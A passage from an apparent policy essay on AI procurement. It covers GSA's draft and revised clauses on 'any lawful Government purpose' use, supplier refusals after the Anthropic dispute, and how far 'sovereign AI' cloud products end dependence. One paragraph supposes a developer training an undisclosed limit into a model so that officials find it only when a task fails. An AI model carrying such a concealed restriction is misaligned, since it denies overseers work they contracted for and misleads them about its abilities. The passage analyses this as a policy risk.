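The harder problem is who builds and maintains this layer. Palantir's Maven already sits between several firms' models and the officers who use them. A government that could easily swap models but bought the connecting software from one firm would depend on that firm instead. Even Wei and Shu keep their own system's internal methods secret. A state that adopted the system would need its code and the right to change it, much as armed forces need technical data and control of interfaces to repair modular weapons. Wei and Shu's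 most useful proposal for a buyer may be to judge a system partly by whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

### Should government be able to use a model for any lawful purpose?

A government can also try to remove a supplier's veto by contract. GSA's draft AI clause from March gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* noted that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

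The June revision dropped both terms. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* quotes the new license as "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. Will's account of the changes after June does not mention either term coming back. GSA's decision to drop the terms did not change Hegseth's separate "any lawful use" order for the Pentagon.

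The argument for such a term is about who has the right to decide. Voters can remove a president, and a legislature can forbid a practice, but neither chose the people who write a developer's usage policy. The practical worries from the Anthropic dispute also apply, since every supplier could add its own limits, and some of those limits might be worse. On this view, courts, legislators and inspectors general should stop abuses because they answer to the public rather than to a company's owners.

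One argument against requiring suppliers to permit any lawful use is that the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, sometimes in secret. A court can review their opinion only if someone learns of the practice and has standing to sue. The law may also not cover a use because nobody foresaw the technology, as Anthropic's chief executive argued about the surveillance of Americans. And if AI replaces the clerks, analysts and soldiers who might have objected to a questionable program, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few objections left.

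A company's refusal is a poor substitute for theirs, though. The company may refuse for commercial reasons or give in to save a contract, and the government can often find another that will agree. But a refusal can at least force the government to look for one, which takes time and may attract attention, as it did in February 2026.

The March wording explicitly exempted suppliers from having to retrain a model or change its weights. A developer determined to keep a limit could therefore have removed it from the written policy, which officials can read and negotiate over, and trained it into the model instead. Officials might then have discovered the limit only when a task failed.

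The June approach seems better for most civilian work. A license tied to a described task gives the agency a firm right to use the system for that task, and each new use requires a new order, which leaves a record. Legislatures could set limits on the few uses that worry people most, such as mass surveillance. Those limits would bind every supplier and stay in force when the government changed contractors. Until legislatures act, removing the supplier's veto also removes a check, though an unreliable one.

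An agency that can replace its model in a month also has much less need for the term, because one supplier's limit won't delay it for long. The term matters most when every capable supplier refuses, which could mean that a cartel is dictating policy or that the government is asking for something no company wants to be part of.

Other terms in the final clause can also both protect an agency and give officials leverage over a vendor. The government can test a model and suspend it at any time, which protects an agency from a bad product. But it may also test for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology as saying that the final wording left officials "a little bit of room" to "force the hand of a vendor", though less than earlier drafts had.

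### Do "sovereign AI" products end dependence?

Companies now sell products that they say will protect governments outside the United States from losing access because of an American order. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, surveys what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI offer under the name of sovereignty. It concludes that the products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". The last column of the table is based partly on the study's findings and partly on who would supply the next chip, update or model.

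| Product | What the buyer gains | What still depends on the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia "AI factory" | Computing at home, often run by a national telecom firm | New chips, and software that is costly to rewrite for a rival's chips |
| US cloud with "sovereignty controls" | Local storage, and sometimes sole possession of the encryption keys | The whole service, which the US firm still owns and runs |
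| US cloud technology run by a local partner | Daily operation by a local company under local law | The underlying technology and its updates |
| Disconnected cloud | A service that can run without an outside connection | Updates and replacement parts |
| OpenAI for Countries | Local hosting and adaptation to local needs | The models, which the buyer can't inspect or modify |

These products meet real needs. Many keep government records inside the country, and some gave local developers their first access to powerful chips. Microsoft's customers can hold their own encryption keys and make their data unreadable to the company. But this protects them more against spying than against withdrawal, because the keys can't restore a service that has stopped. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. As Meinhardt and colleagues point out, the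 companies implicitly admit by this promise that such an order could reach them.

Who owns a cloud matters as much as where it is located. In France, the defense company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. Amazon keeps its European Sovereign Cloud separate from its global network and employs only EU residents to run it. But Amazon owns that cloud through German subsidiaries, so it offers weaker legal protection against American orders than S3NS does. Both clouds are likely to need updates from an American company eventually.

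Suppliers have a strong interest in how governments define sovereignty because demand for sovereign AI is large. Nvidia reportedly earns about $30 billion from it, or 14 percent of its revenue, and by June 2026 had helped set up AI factories in 25 countries. Suppliers can also change their plans. OpenAI had 18 country partnerships under way that month but had shelved Stargate UK, a data-center project that Britain was counting on.

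Meinhardt and colleagues consider complete self-sufficiency practically impossible and advise governments to seek more choice instead, with open-source AI as one way to get it. A government could compare these products by asking what would happen the day after an export ban. A disconnected cloud with an open-weight model would probably keep working until its chips wore out or its users needed something newer. A local data center that runs only OpenAI's models might still have power, staff and chips, but no right to keep using the models.
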